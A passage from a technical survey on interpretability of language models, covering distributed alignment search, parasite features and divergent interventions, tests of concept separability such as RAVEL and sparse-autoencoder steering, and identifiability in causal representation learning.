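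Their example is h₃ in the three-neuron network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using only the remainder to swap 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the null-space test would reject the neuron that carries the number. The same calculation for the supposedly illusory v gives 2.6, which is closer to 5.

This result depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 first, as in an ordinary swap along a direction, makes both h₃ and v give exactly 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the illusory effect larger, but here rescaling removes the effect. Either way, the test does not single out v in the network that Makelov and colleagues designed to illustrate the problem.

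We can also treat v as a real pathway by writing the network's output as x − x + x, where the first x comes from v, the −x comes from the perpendicular direction (−0.71, 0.71, 0), and the last x comes from h₃. Swapping along v replaces the first x, and the other two terms still cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP in GPT-2 could similarly contain two signals that normally cancel. They think this is unlikely because directions like v exist even with random weights, and it would be surprising if every apparently unused MLP contained strong signals that cancelled almost exactly.

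Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, in a model that does the task correctly 91.6% of the time, so they consider the search a failure rather than a misleading success. They also argue that the preference measure can exaggerate small effects. For example, reducing the probability of the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25% removes half of the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal and that three components with an effect this large would together change the answer.

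Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This experiment is weaker evidence because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues note, DAS only had to find some way to return the source's answer.

The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name-position search, they got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so a researcher who compared locations by IIA would have chosen the right one. They make a good case that a direction shouldn't be rejected just because part of it lies in the null space, though a high IIA may still not be enough to show that the model uses the direction.

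### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* describes a broader problem that doesn't depend on the null space. For example, we could take a language model that makes English verbs agree with their subjects in number and add to one layer a neuron whose value is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. If the neuron has no outgoing connections, the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

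Intervening on a direction at 45° between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number can give a misleading result. Replacing the component for "the man" along this direction with the component for "the woman" can change the verb from "is" to "are". The model can't be using the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, because no later part of the model uses the gender neuron's value, but the result suggests that it is.

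The two halves of this direction have names:

- A **discriminative direction** separates inputs by a variable. Every hidden state for one value lies above some threshold δ_d along it, and every hidden state for the other value lies below −δ_d.
- A **steering direction** controls the output. The network shows one behaviour whenever the hidden state is above a threshold δ_u along it, and the other behaviour whenever it is below −δ_u.

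An alignment map finds a parasite feature when it uses a direction that discriminates between inputs to move hidden states along a causally independent steering direction. This can happen in real models without an added neuron, because they have many directions that separate inputs by properties irrelevant to the task.

Removing the null-space part of a direction does not necessarily expose a parasite feature. The feature's discriminative direction may affect the output on other tasks, and its steering direction may be one that the model normally uses. For example, gender affects the model's choice between "he" and "she" but not its choice between "is" and "are".

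*Parasite Features* doesn't precisely define "causally independent", which is the weak point in the definition. It proposes two conditions, either of which should usually be sufficient: the two properties are unrelated in the data, as gender and verb number are, or moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect where the steering direction changes the output. Neither condition is necessary, so deciding whether a feature is parasitic still takes some judgement.

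### Why linear maps can create them

The main theorem in *Parasite Features* shows that an invertible linear map can link a discriminative direction d to a steering direction u, even if the two have nothing to do with each other. It makes three assumptions:

1. **Steerability.** A steering direction exists for the output behaviour.
2. **Discrimination.** A discriminative direction exists for the input variable.
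3. **Sufficient separation.** The directions d and u are not parallel, and gap / spread > (max + δ_u) / 2δ_d.

Here, "gap" is the smallest distance between any hidden state and a steering threshold, and "max" is the largest distance of any hidden state from zero along u. "Spread" is the largest difference along d between two inputs with the same value of the variable.

The proof relies on the fact that a general linear map, unlike a rotation, can read along one direction and write along another. If d and u are perpendicular, the swap can take the form

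h′ = h_b + [d · (h_s − h_b)] (d + λu)

The number λ sets how strongly a difference along d moves the hidden state along u. It must be large enough that a swap between different values crosses the steering threshold, but small enough that a swap between equal values does not. The third assumption guarantees that such a λ exists.

Suppose feminine subjects score above 1 along d and masculine subjects below −1, with a spread of 0.2 within each group. All hidden states lie between −2 and −1.5 along u, where values below −1 produce "is" and values above 1 produce "are". The gap between the states and the "is" threshold is 0.5, and the maximum absolute value along u is 2, so λ can be anywhere between (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. With λ = 2, swapping a feminine subject into a masculine one adds at least 4 along u, which changes "is" to "are". Swapping two masculine subjects shifts the state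 by at most 0.4 along u and leaves "is" in place.

The proof counts a swap between equal values as correct if the output stays the same. This matches the algorithm only if the network already gives the algorithm's answers without intervention. That is true of a carry in addition, but not of gender and verb number, since the model normally writes "is" after "the woman". In the gender case, the construction therefore reproduces the changes the algorithm predicts, but not all of its answers.

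A second theorem covers rotations, which must read and write along the same direction and so cannot amplify the difference. The theorem requires δ_d to be greater than max + δ_u and the variation within each group to be limited. In the example, the groups would have to lie beyond 3 and −3 along d instead of 1 and −1. Plain DAS is therefore less prone to parasite features, though it can still find them.

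### Gender that controls verbs, and a false carry

*Parasite Features* tests this with maps only slightly more flexible than those of DAS. A "rotation+linear" map rotates the whole hidden state and then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates. The swap replaces only the first coordinate. For comparison, the researchers trained plain rotations with a single swapped dimension.

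For the first experiment, they wrote sentence openings with singular subjects, such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", and trained maps to produce singular verbs for men and plural verbs for women. They used 400 pairs for training and 50 for testing. In Pythia-1b, rotation+linear maps gave gender strong control over the verb in many layers. Plain rotations also had some effect, but less consistently.

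The advantage of rotation+linear maps over rotations varied between models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best rotation+linear map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the factors were 12 and 13 respectively, so the extra flexibility did not help.

A model is very unlikely to use gender to choose between "is" and "are". It is more likely to use a carry in addition, and MIB includes the carry as a variable to look for. Plain rotations could not align it reliably in Llama 3.1 8B, but a rotation+linear map at layer 20 succeeded on at least 96.6% of test swaps. Rotations alone may have been too simple to find a real carry variable.

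Removing the two dimensions used by the map reduced accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, which suggests that Llama makes little use of them when adding. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left accuracy at about 99.1%. The researchers also trained maps to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, and every choice worked at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible addition algorithm adds 7 when there is a carry, so the success with 10 is weak evidence of how Llama adds.

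They then plotted how the output changed as they moved prompts to different points in the plane of the two learned coordinates. In both experiments, the two groups of inputs lay at opposite ends of one diagonal, in a region where the output didn't change, but moving along the other diagonal did change it.

Suppose problems without a carry lie near (−1, 1) and those with a carry near (1, −1). Swapping only the first coordinate moves a problem to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), where neither group lies and the answer changes. Swapping both coordinates would move it to where the other group lies, and the answer would stay the same. If the plane contained the carry, swapping both coordinates should change the answer too.

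As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of map on real subject-verb number agreement in Pythia-1b. At the best layer, the swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 74. The representations of singular and plural subjects lay inside the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, so the direction that separated the inputs could also control the output.

None of this proves that Llama has no carry variable. It might encode one nonlinearly or in another place.

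### Hidden states the model would not produce

False findings like these often involve hidden states that no input produces. In the three-neuron network, the swap along v sets h₂ to 2, although h₂ is 0 for every input. Even swapping one coordinate between two natural hidden states can produce an unnatural one. If the natural hidden states fill a disc of radius 1, swapping the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that some swap produces a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

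The same paper calls such states divergent and distinguishes harmless from pernicious cases. A change confined to the null space of all later computation is harmless to a claim about the output. An unusual combination of values is also harmless if later layers use only the sign of one of them and that sign stays the same. Whether a change is harmless depends on the claim, because a change that has no effect on the final output may still alter an intermediate layer that a researcher wants to explain.

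In pernicious cases, the intervention activates a hidden pathway. The researchers illustrate this with a small network that puts an input in class A if any of three neurons is active. The third neuron is inactive for every natural input. Adding the average difference between classes A and B to a class B input moves it to class A, as intended. But in one of the two cases, only the third neuron is active, so the intervention produces the right answer through a pathway that natural class A inputs never use.

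In an extended version of the network, an input altered this way still counts as class A in most contexts, but a context value between 0.75 and 1 switches it to a third class, C. Natural inputs don't switch in that range. A researcher who tested only lower values would miss the problem.

The proposed remedy penalises swaps that lead to unnatural states. It averages the hidden states of natural inputs that already have the combination of values the swap should produce, then adds a penalty for the distance between this average and the swapped state. On the price-range task from the Boundless DAS study, the penalty at low weights brought the swapped states closer to natural ones without reducing IIA.

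They also tested, on artificial data with ten classes, a version that applies only to the variables' subspaces. It reduced the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 99%. Alignments trained this way transferred better to classes they hadn't been trained on.

The method reduces divergence in general and doesn't distinguish harmful divergent states from harmless ones. It also requires natural examples of the desired combination, which may not exist. For instance, an algorithm may have separate variables for the sum of the units digits and the carry, but no addition problem has a units sum of 12 and no carry. The steering direction of a parasite feature may also be active in normal operation, so a swap can produce a state that looks natural but that the model would reach only from quite different inputs.

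### Several algorithms can fit the same network

Even without a parasite feature, a network may have more than one good alignment. According to *Parasite Features*, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that causal abstraction is non-identifiable, meaning that several algorithms or alignments can fit the evidence for the same network. The three-neuron network is a simple example, because copying x once and computing x − x + x describe it equally well.

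Non-uniqueness is a separate problem from parasitism. A network could have a single best alignment that is parasitic, or several that all describe real parts of its computation. But parasite features make non-uniqueness worse by adding alignments that a faithful method should reject. In the Llama experiment, a carry could appear to add any number from 1 to 10. A high IIA therefore supports an algorithm only to the extent that plausible alternative algorithms score lower on the same test.

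### Checking an alignment

Ablation tests whether the model needs the subspace. It provided some of the best evidence against the carry variable, but other components may compensate for whatever an ablation removes. The drop to 98.8% was slightly larger than the usual drop for random subspaces, so the two dimensions may contribute slightly.

A large drop doesn't prove that an alignment is faithful either. In the gender example, removing the subspace could damage verb agreement because the model uses the steering half of it. Ablation also can't test a task that the model doesn't perform, such as choosing verb number by gender.

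**Random-subspace baselines** show how often a swap succeeds without a meaningful direction. Steele, Wen and Han (*One mechanism for many mental spaces*, 2026) studied how models distinguish an object's real colour from its colour in a painting, a belief or some other context. They swapped activations in Qwen2.5-3B to make it answer with the colour from the painting.

| Direction or subspace swapped | Success rate |
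|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.583 |
| Difference between the two averages | 0.583 |
| DAS, one dimension | 0.883 |
| DAS, two dimensions | 0.967 |
| DAS, four dimensions | 1.000 |

The random direction succeeded more than half the time because information about the painting's colour leaked through it. Without this baseline, 0.583 might have looked like evidence that the difference between the averages encodes the context. A single random direction isn't enough because results can vary widely between draws. In a related test that added directions instead of swapping them, three random draws gave success rates from 0.02 to 0.57, so Steele and colleagues used 20.

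A random baseline measures leakage and the effect of the subspace's size, but it doesn't account for optimisation. A parasite feature can easily beat random directions, because training has selected it for its effect. A stricter baseline trains the same kind of map on a variable the model clearly doesn't use, as in the experiments with gender and with carries that add 7.

Steele and colleagues also found that, in three models, subspaces trained on one kind of context, such as hypotheticals, controlled other kinds, such as beliefs, well above the random baseline. This transfer is harder to explain as overfitting, but a parasite feature could also transfer if its two directions were present in both tasks.

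Inspecting the intervention landscape can reveal whether natural inputs lie in the regions that produce their own outputs. A two-dimensional subspace is easy to plot, but one with hundreds of dimensions would need many plots, each of which could miss the relevant directions. The plots also include points that no input reaches, so some regions may reflect hidden pathways. Angles in the plots can also be misleading, because a linear map can stretch the plane and make directions look perpendicular when they aren't perpendicular in the hidden state.

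## The assumption that concepts can be separated

A subspace that controls subject number may also control tense. The usual checks on an alignment concern one concept at a time, so they would miss this. A researcher who wants to change one concept and leave the rest alone has to assume that the concepts can be separated, which can mean three things:

- **Linear separability** concerns the values of one concept. A hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) divides the hidden states for one value from those for the others.
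- **Causal separability** concerns two concepts. Each can change while the other stays fixed.
- **Non-interference** concerns the subspaces that carry two concepts. Changing the hidden state within one subspace leaves the other concept alone.

Linear separability doesn't guarantee causal separability. Linear probes might read a city's country and continent from the hidden state without error, but no city is in both France and Asia, so the continent can't change freely while the country stays fixed.

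Concepts that can vary independently can still interfere with each other in a model's representations. In the smallest GRUs that repeat a sequence of tokens, for example, the tokens at two positions can vary independently, but no linear subspace contains one without the other.

### Which concepts can vary freely

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define causal separability by the words a model could output. A two-valued concept such as male/female has pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if a suitable word exists for every combination of their values.

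English/French and male/female pass this test because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English/French and English/Russian fail it because the fourth combination would have to be a word that is both French and Russian.

Whether two concepts are causally separable doesn't depend on how a network represents them or how often their combinations occur. If most French text were about men, male/female and English/French would still be causally separable. But a probe trained to detect French could pick up the correlation with gender, while a direction computed from translated word pairs would not.

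### Why right angles depend on the coordinates

Separable concepts need not have perpendicular directions, because ordinary angles in a language model's output space depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. A token's score is f(x) · g(y), the dot product of the final hidden state and the token's vector. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every g(y) with A g(y) and every f(x) with (A⁻¹)ᵀ f(x) leaves all the scores unchanged. The training objective depends only on these scores, so its value is the same for both versions.

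Suppose the language direction is (1, 0) and the gender direction is (0, 1). A hidden state of (2, 3) scores 2 for language and 3 for gender. If we change the coordinates so that each token vector (a, b) becomes (a + b, b), the language direction is still (1, 0), but the gender direction becomes (1, 1), and the angle between them shrinks from 90 to 45 degrees. The hidden state becomes (2, 1), which still scores 2 for language and 3 for gender.

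*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) generalises this point by treating the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same. A claim about right angles makes sense only if the permitted changes of coordinates preserve right angles.

Park and colleagues look for a measure of angle that doesn't have this problem. They consider a word drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. If we learn that the word is French, we learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They assume that this holds for all causally separable concepts, and derive the causal inner product

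⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

where u and v are concept directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors across the vocabulary. Causally separable concepts should have an inner product of zero.

In the example, suppose the token vectors originally had uncorrelated coordinates with a variance of 1. After the change of coordinates, the matrices are

Σ = [2 1; 1 1] and Σ⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2]

with semicolons between rows. Multiplying Σ⁻¹ by the gender direction (1, 1) gives (0, 1), whose ordinary product with the language direction (1, 0) is zero. The two concepts are perpendicular again.

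The same calculation shows that the best direction for reading a concept is not always the best one to add when steering. Adding the gender direction (1, 1) to the hidden state raises the gender score by 2 but also raises the language score by 1. Adding (0, 1) instead raises the gender score by 1 and leaves the language score unchanged.

The formula is one of many that would work. Making d separable concepts perpendicular imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions on the inner product, which leaves d of its parameters free. Park and colleagues set these in the simplest way and acknowledge that they have no principle for doing so.

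### What near-orthogonality shows

Park and colleagues tested the formula on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, while related concepts, such as those concerning verbs, overlapped more. They also steered the model from male to female after "Long live the". The most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen", but the odds of "King" against "king" hardly changed, so the intervention had little effect on capitalisation.

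Near-orthogonality is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the orthogonality Park and colleagues observed occurs almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't.

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, therefore paid most attention to the exceptions. They applied the causal inner product to 28 pairs of languages in three models. When two pairs had no language in common, their directions were usually nearly perpendicular, and the overlaps that remained followed known relationships between languages. Those overlaps are harder to attribute to high-dimensional geometry. Adding the language directions shifted the odds of individual words but had only a limited effect on the text the models generated.

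Ordinary angles can be informative too. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* shows that gradient descent can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular, even though the training objective doesn't require it.

All of this concerns the space in which the model scores its next token. Park and colleagues leave the middle layers, where most searches for concepts are done, to future work. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes steering without side effects as an ideal that depends on causal separability. Researchers have to measure what else a method changes to find out how close it comes to that ideal.

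### RAVEL's two-sided test

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this purpose. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of the 3,552 cities has six attributes: country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

Suppose a researcher has found a subspace for a city's country. The base input is a question about which country Paris is in, and the source input is "Tokyo is a large city". After the researcher replaces the subspace's value in the base run with its value from the source run, the model should answer "Japan". If the researcher makes the same swap while the model completes "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French", because the swap should change only the country.

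The **Cause** score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value. The **Iso** (isolation) score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes. The **Disentangle** score is the mean of the two. An intervention that did nothing would score 0 on Cause and, if the model answered every question correctly, 1 on Iso, for a Disentangle score of 0.5. It is therefore best to look at Cause and Iso separately.

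Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause, so nothing discourages it from finding a subspace that carries several attributes. Huang and colleagues added the isolation test to the loss and called the result multi-task DAS:

loss = error on the target attribute + average error on the other attributes

The correct answer is the source's value in the first term and the base's value in the second. For cities, the second term averages over five attributes. The table gives the Disentangle scores, as percentages, for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

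| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole hidden state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Selected neurons, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Huang and colleagues applied multi-task training to two methods, and it helped both. Larger units generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. Isolation also improved with depth. For a city's country, the Iso score of multi-task DAS rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

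Multi-task DAS could separate language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. The same pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods, which suggests that the problem lies in the model's representations rather than in one method's training. Latitude and longitude can vary independently in the world, but the methods couldn't change them separately in the network. However, Huang and colleagues searched only at the last token of each entity's name, so a better separation may exist elsewhere.

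The test also penalises some changes that make sense. If Paris were in Japan, it would be in Asia, but RAVEL counts a change of continent as a failure of isolation. Huang and colleagues note that a city's country entails its continent and that perfect scores may be unattainable. A low Iso score can therefore mean either that the method found too large a subspace or that the model keeps its facts consistent.

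### Later results on RAVEL

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported the best results on the benchmark at the time, using Llama 3 8B. Its hypernetwork takes a description such as "the country of a city", chooses the token positions to intervene on, and constructs a 128-dimensional subspace of the model's 4,096-dimensional representation.

This flexibility creates a new way to pass the test without separating anything in the model. The hypernetwork has access to both the attribute to change and the model's processing of the question, so it could get high Cause and Iso scores by learning to intervene only when the question is about that attribute. Sun and colleagues masked the base prompt from the hypernetwork to guard against trivial solutions, and they acknowledge that any powerful method may add information to a model instead of finding what is already there.

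*SAEBench* (2025) adapted RAVEL to sparse autoencoders by learning which features to copy from one city to another. On this kind of test, *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports a Cause score of 0.6, about twice that of other sparse autoencoders with similarly few active features, and an isolation score of 0.65. Its autoencoder still failed a large share of both the Cause and isolation tests.

Multi-task training doesn't guarantee a good result on newer models either. Li and colleagues used it to isolate a city's language in Llama 3.1 8B, with five training pairs about language for every pair about another attribute. The resulting subspace is the one with an overall IIA of only 14.3%.

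### Features that look separate but don't steer separately

A method can appear to isolate concepts perfectly until interventions show that it does not. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 382,000 sentences from a grammar that let them control four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They could also make two values, such as positive sentiment and science as the subject area, occur together more often.

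They used these sentences to train probes and several types of sparse autoencoder on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. The concepts were well separated by the usual correlational measures. Each probe detected its own concept and performed at chance on the others, and most autoencoder features were sensitive to only one concept. The main flaw was that the autoencoders split each concept over many features, so predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten features.

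Correlation between concepts had little effect on how well probes identified them until it passed 0.5. A type of autoencoder trained on the differences between pairs of sentences was stable even when two concepts always occurred together.

Mueller and colleagues then steered the feature that correlated best with each concept, setting it to five times its highest natural value. They used probes on the final layer to measure how much the log-odds of each concept changed, and calculated

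selectivity = change in the target / total change in the values of other concepts

The table shows the mean selectivity when the correlation was 0.1, with the best feature in brackets.

| Sparse autoencoder | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| Top-K | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Trained on differences | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |

The denominator adds up many changes, so these figures make the features look less selective than they are. The four concepts have eleven values, about eight of which belong to concepts other than the target. A feature with a selectivity of 0.29 changes those eight values, on average, 43% as much as it changes its target, which is still a large side effect for a feature that seemed to represent one concept.

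When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the effect almost exactly equalled the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98, so an interaction between features wasn't the cause. They call features whose effects add in this way disjoint. For example, suppose one feature raises sentiment by 2 and tense by 1, and another raises tense by 3. If steering both raises sentiment by 2 and tense by 4, the features don't interact, but the first one still disturbs tense. Showing that two subspaces don't interact therefore doesn't show that a researcher can change one concept alone.

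The intervention was strong and may have produced hidden states that ordinary sentences would not. The feature that best detects a concept in the input may also differ from the one that best controls it in the output, as with the neuron that writes "John". Milder steering or a better choice of feature might have fewer side effects. But the correlational measures did not reveal the problem, so they can't replace an intervention.

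### Side effects in hierarchies of concepts

RAVEL tests for side effects by applying an edit to a city and checking the city's other attributes. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) also checked whether an edit meant for one group of inputs disturbed another group.

Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE), learns a linear map from the representation of a child concept, such as "Tokyo", to that of its parent, such as "Japan". It then uses an approximate inverse of the map to find a direction for each parent. To move Paris from France to Germany, the researchers subtract the direction for France and add the direction for Germany at every layer. The edit succeeds if the model then gives Germany a higher probability than France.

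To measure side effects, they applied the same edit to a member of a third group, such as a Spanish city, and counted how often a previously correct answer became wrong. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, were as follows:

| Method | Causality | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| LHE | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Linear classifier (SVM) | 0.35 | 0.19 |
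| Average of the child representations | 0.16 | 0.06 |

LHE scored 0.21 higher than the classifier on causality and only 0.02 higher on side effects. Simple averaging had the fewest side effects, but it rarely changed the answer it was meant to change. The ratio of causality to side effects is about 2.7 for both LHE and averaging, so LHE's advantage over averaging is mainly that it changes the intended answer more often.

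Sakata and colleagues also handled entailment in a way that avoids RAVEL's problem with continents. They edited only the direct parent, which for Tokyo is its country, and then asked the model about each level separately. If an edit moves Tokyo from Japan to China, the model should still place it in Eastern Asia and Asia. If the edit moves Tokyo to France, the region should become Western Europe and the continent Europe.

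For locations in Llama 3.1 8B, LHE preserved the higher levels in 85% of cases where they should have stayed the same. When all three levels should have changed, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. The continent changed more often than the country, so the changes in region and continent didn't simply follow from a change of country. A single direction apparently carries some information about several levels.

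### Training features to be nearly orthogonal

Another approach is to change the model so that its features interfere less. In *Superposition Without Interference*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) fine-tuned a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on the overlap between its features. They inserted the autoencoder halfway through Gemma 2 2B, froze its feature directions and fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems.

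They prove an upper bound on the error from shifting one feature by δ. The bound includes δ² times the sum of that feature's squared overlaps with all the other features, so smaller overlaps make it tighter. But 65,536 features can't all be perpendicular in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The Welch bound implies that each feature's squared overlaps add up to at least 27 on average, even if individual overlaps are only about 0.02. Their bound is therefore loose at this scale. Interference may be much smaller in practice, because the autoencoder keeps only the 20 most active features at each token.

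To test the model, Miller and colleagues found 12 features for men's first names and took 30 problems that involved men. They swapped each name's feature for each of the others, which gave 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 tests. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Mathematical accuracy stayed about the same.

The results for side effects are less clear. Without a penalty, 76.3% of the original text survived the swap in the same order. This fell to 74.6% and 73.0% at two intermediate penalties, but was 77.3% at the strongest. Preserving the mathematics is also an easy test of isolation, because the answer doesn't depend on the person's name. The experiment shows that training can make some concepts easier to swap, but not that they were separable in the original model.

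### How many isolation tests are enough

With n concepts, there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs to check, or 90 for ten concepts. The order matters because a city's country can change from France to Germany while its continent stays the same, but its continent can't change without its country changing too. The researcher should therefore decide in advance which pairs ought to pass.

Ten two-valued concepts also have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint settings, and pairwise checks can miss two kinds of problem that depend on them.

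Suppose a later layer switches to the past tense when its input rises by more than 1.5. Changing subject number raises the input by 1, and so does changing sentiment. Neither change alone affects tense, so both pass their pairwise checks, but making both together switches the tense.

An intervention on number might leave tense unchanged in statements but change it in questions. If 5% of the test sentences were questions and the intervention changed tense in all of them, the isolation score would still be 95%.

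Repeating the 90 checks from every joint setting would take 1,024 × 90 = 92,160 checks, and a hundred two-valued concepts would have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ joint settings. With ten concepts, changing two at a time and checking each of the other eight takes only 45 × 8 = 360 checks. This would catch the change of tense in the first example, but not an effect that requires changing three concepts at once.

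If the effects of interventions added up, a researcher could measure how each of ten interventions affected each of ten concepts and use those 100 numbers to predict the effects of every combination. Mueller and colleagues found that effects nearly added up for pairs of features, but they tested only two features at a time, in two fairly small models. Strongly separating sets reduce the number of concept interventions by changing several concepts at once, but researchers who use them still need to make these checks on a trained network.

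The data may also lack some combinations of concept values, as in Joshi and colleagues' example, where sentiment and topic always change together.

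## How many interventions recover every underlying variable

The searches described so far all start with a concept that a researcher has labelled. In causal representation learning, researchers study when the data alone are enough to recover the variables that generated them. An unknown mixing function f, which may be nonlinear, turns d hidden variables, Z₁ to Z_d, into observations X = f(Z). The learner gets one dataset for each concept intervention and usually an observational dataset, generated by the same process without intervention.

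The hidden variables may influence one another. A causal graph records this with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and most of the theorems assume the graph has no loops. Recovering every variable means finding Z up to order and scale, and usually the graph as well.

### Why a single dataset leaves the variables undetermined

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, illustrate the problem with two hidden variables, where Z₂ influences Z₁:

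Z₁ = −Z₂ + ε₁

Z₂ = ε₂

The noise terms ε₁ and ε₂ are independent, with a variance of 1. The observations are

X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂

X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂

Substituting the first pair of equations into the second gives X₁ = −2ε₁ + 4ε₂ and X₂ = 2ε₁ − 3ε₂. A learner could therefore conclude that the hidden variables are ε₁ and ε₂ and neither influences the other. This explanation fits any amount of observational data exactly as well as the true one. But ε₁ equals Z₁ + Z₂, so the learner would be mistaking a mixture of two concepts for a single concept.

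An intervention on the wrong variable doesn't show which explanation is correct. If the intervention reduces the variance of Z₂ to ¼ in a second dataset, the variance of ε₂ falls to ¼ in both explanations, and both still fit the data equally well.

*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* calls such a rival a "spurious ICA solution", after independent component analysis, a family of methods for separating independent signals. Every graph without loops has one, because each hidden variable is a function of the noise terms, and that function can be made part of f. If f can be nonlinear, the data don't even determine the noise terms.

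A single dataset can be enough when the variables have additional structure. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for polynomial mixing when the range of values each variable can take doesn't depend on the other variables. Many concepts fail this condition. For example, the countries a city could be in depend on its continent.

### One intervention for each variable

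Squires and colleagues distinguish three types of intervention. Applied to Z₁ in the example, they could look like this:

| Type | Z₁ after the intervention | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | −0.5Z₂ + ε₁ | How Z₁ depends on its causes |
| Perfect | New noise, ε₁′ | Z₁ no longer depends on its causes but still varies |
| Do | 3 | Z₁ is constant |

They prove that an observational dataset and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough to recover everything when the mixing and the causal relations are linear. The proof compares precision matrices, which are the inverses of the covariance matrices of X. In the example, the precision matrix is [3.25 4; 4 5] in the observational data and [6.25 7; 7 8] after the variance of Z₂ falls to ¼. The difference is

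[3 3; 3 3]

Both rows are multiples of (1, 1), which picks out X₁ + X₂, and this sum is Z₂. The difference has rank 1 because Z₂ has no causes. Intervening on a variable with causes generally gives a difference of rank 2.

Finding Z₁ takes another intervention. Suppose a third dataset replaces Z₁ with independent noise. Z₁ and Z₂ are then uncorrelated, and the only combination of the observations that is uncorrelated with X₁ + X₂, up to scale, is 0.5X₁ + X₂, which equals Z₁. The same calculation on the observational data would give 1.5X₁ + 2X₂, which is the rival's mixture Z₁ + Z₂. With more variables, the algorithm starts with those that have no causes and moves down the graph.

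The example also shows why the number of interventions has to grow with d. If no intervention targets Z₁, its dependence on Z₂ is the same in every dataset, so a different model with that dependence built into the mixing always fits the data equally well. An intervention on one variable rules this out for that variable only. In the worst case, recovering 1,000 variables takes 1,000 single-variable interventions.

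"Worst case" matters because some targets reveal more than others. An intervention on Z₁ alone would reveal that Z₂ causes Z₁, but preliminary calculations by Squires and colleagues suggest that it would not determine the variables themselves. According to *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026), interventions in linear models with unknown mixing must in general still target at least all but one of the variables when the variables can influence one another in loops.

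Soft interventions reveal less. With one on each variable, a learner can generally work out which variables directly or indirectly cause which others, but the recovered variables may still contain contributions from their causes.

### Nonlinear mixing

Ahuja and colleagues show that one do-intervention per variable is also enough when f is a polynomial, under mild conditions on f and on the range of the variables. Their argument has two steps.

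The learner first looks for variables Ẑ from which a polynomial of the same degree reproduces the observations. Suppose there is one hidden variable z and the degree is two. Both ẑ and ẑ² must be polynomials in z of degree at most two. If ẑ contained z², ẑ² would contain z⁴, so ẑ must be linear in z. With several variables, each recovered variable is a weighted sum of the true ones, plus a constant.

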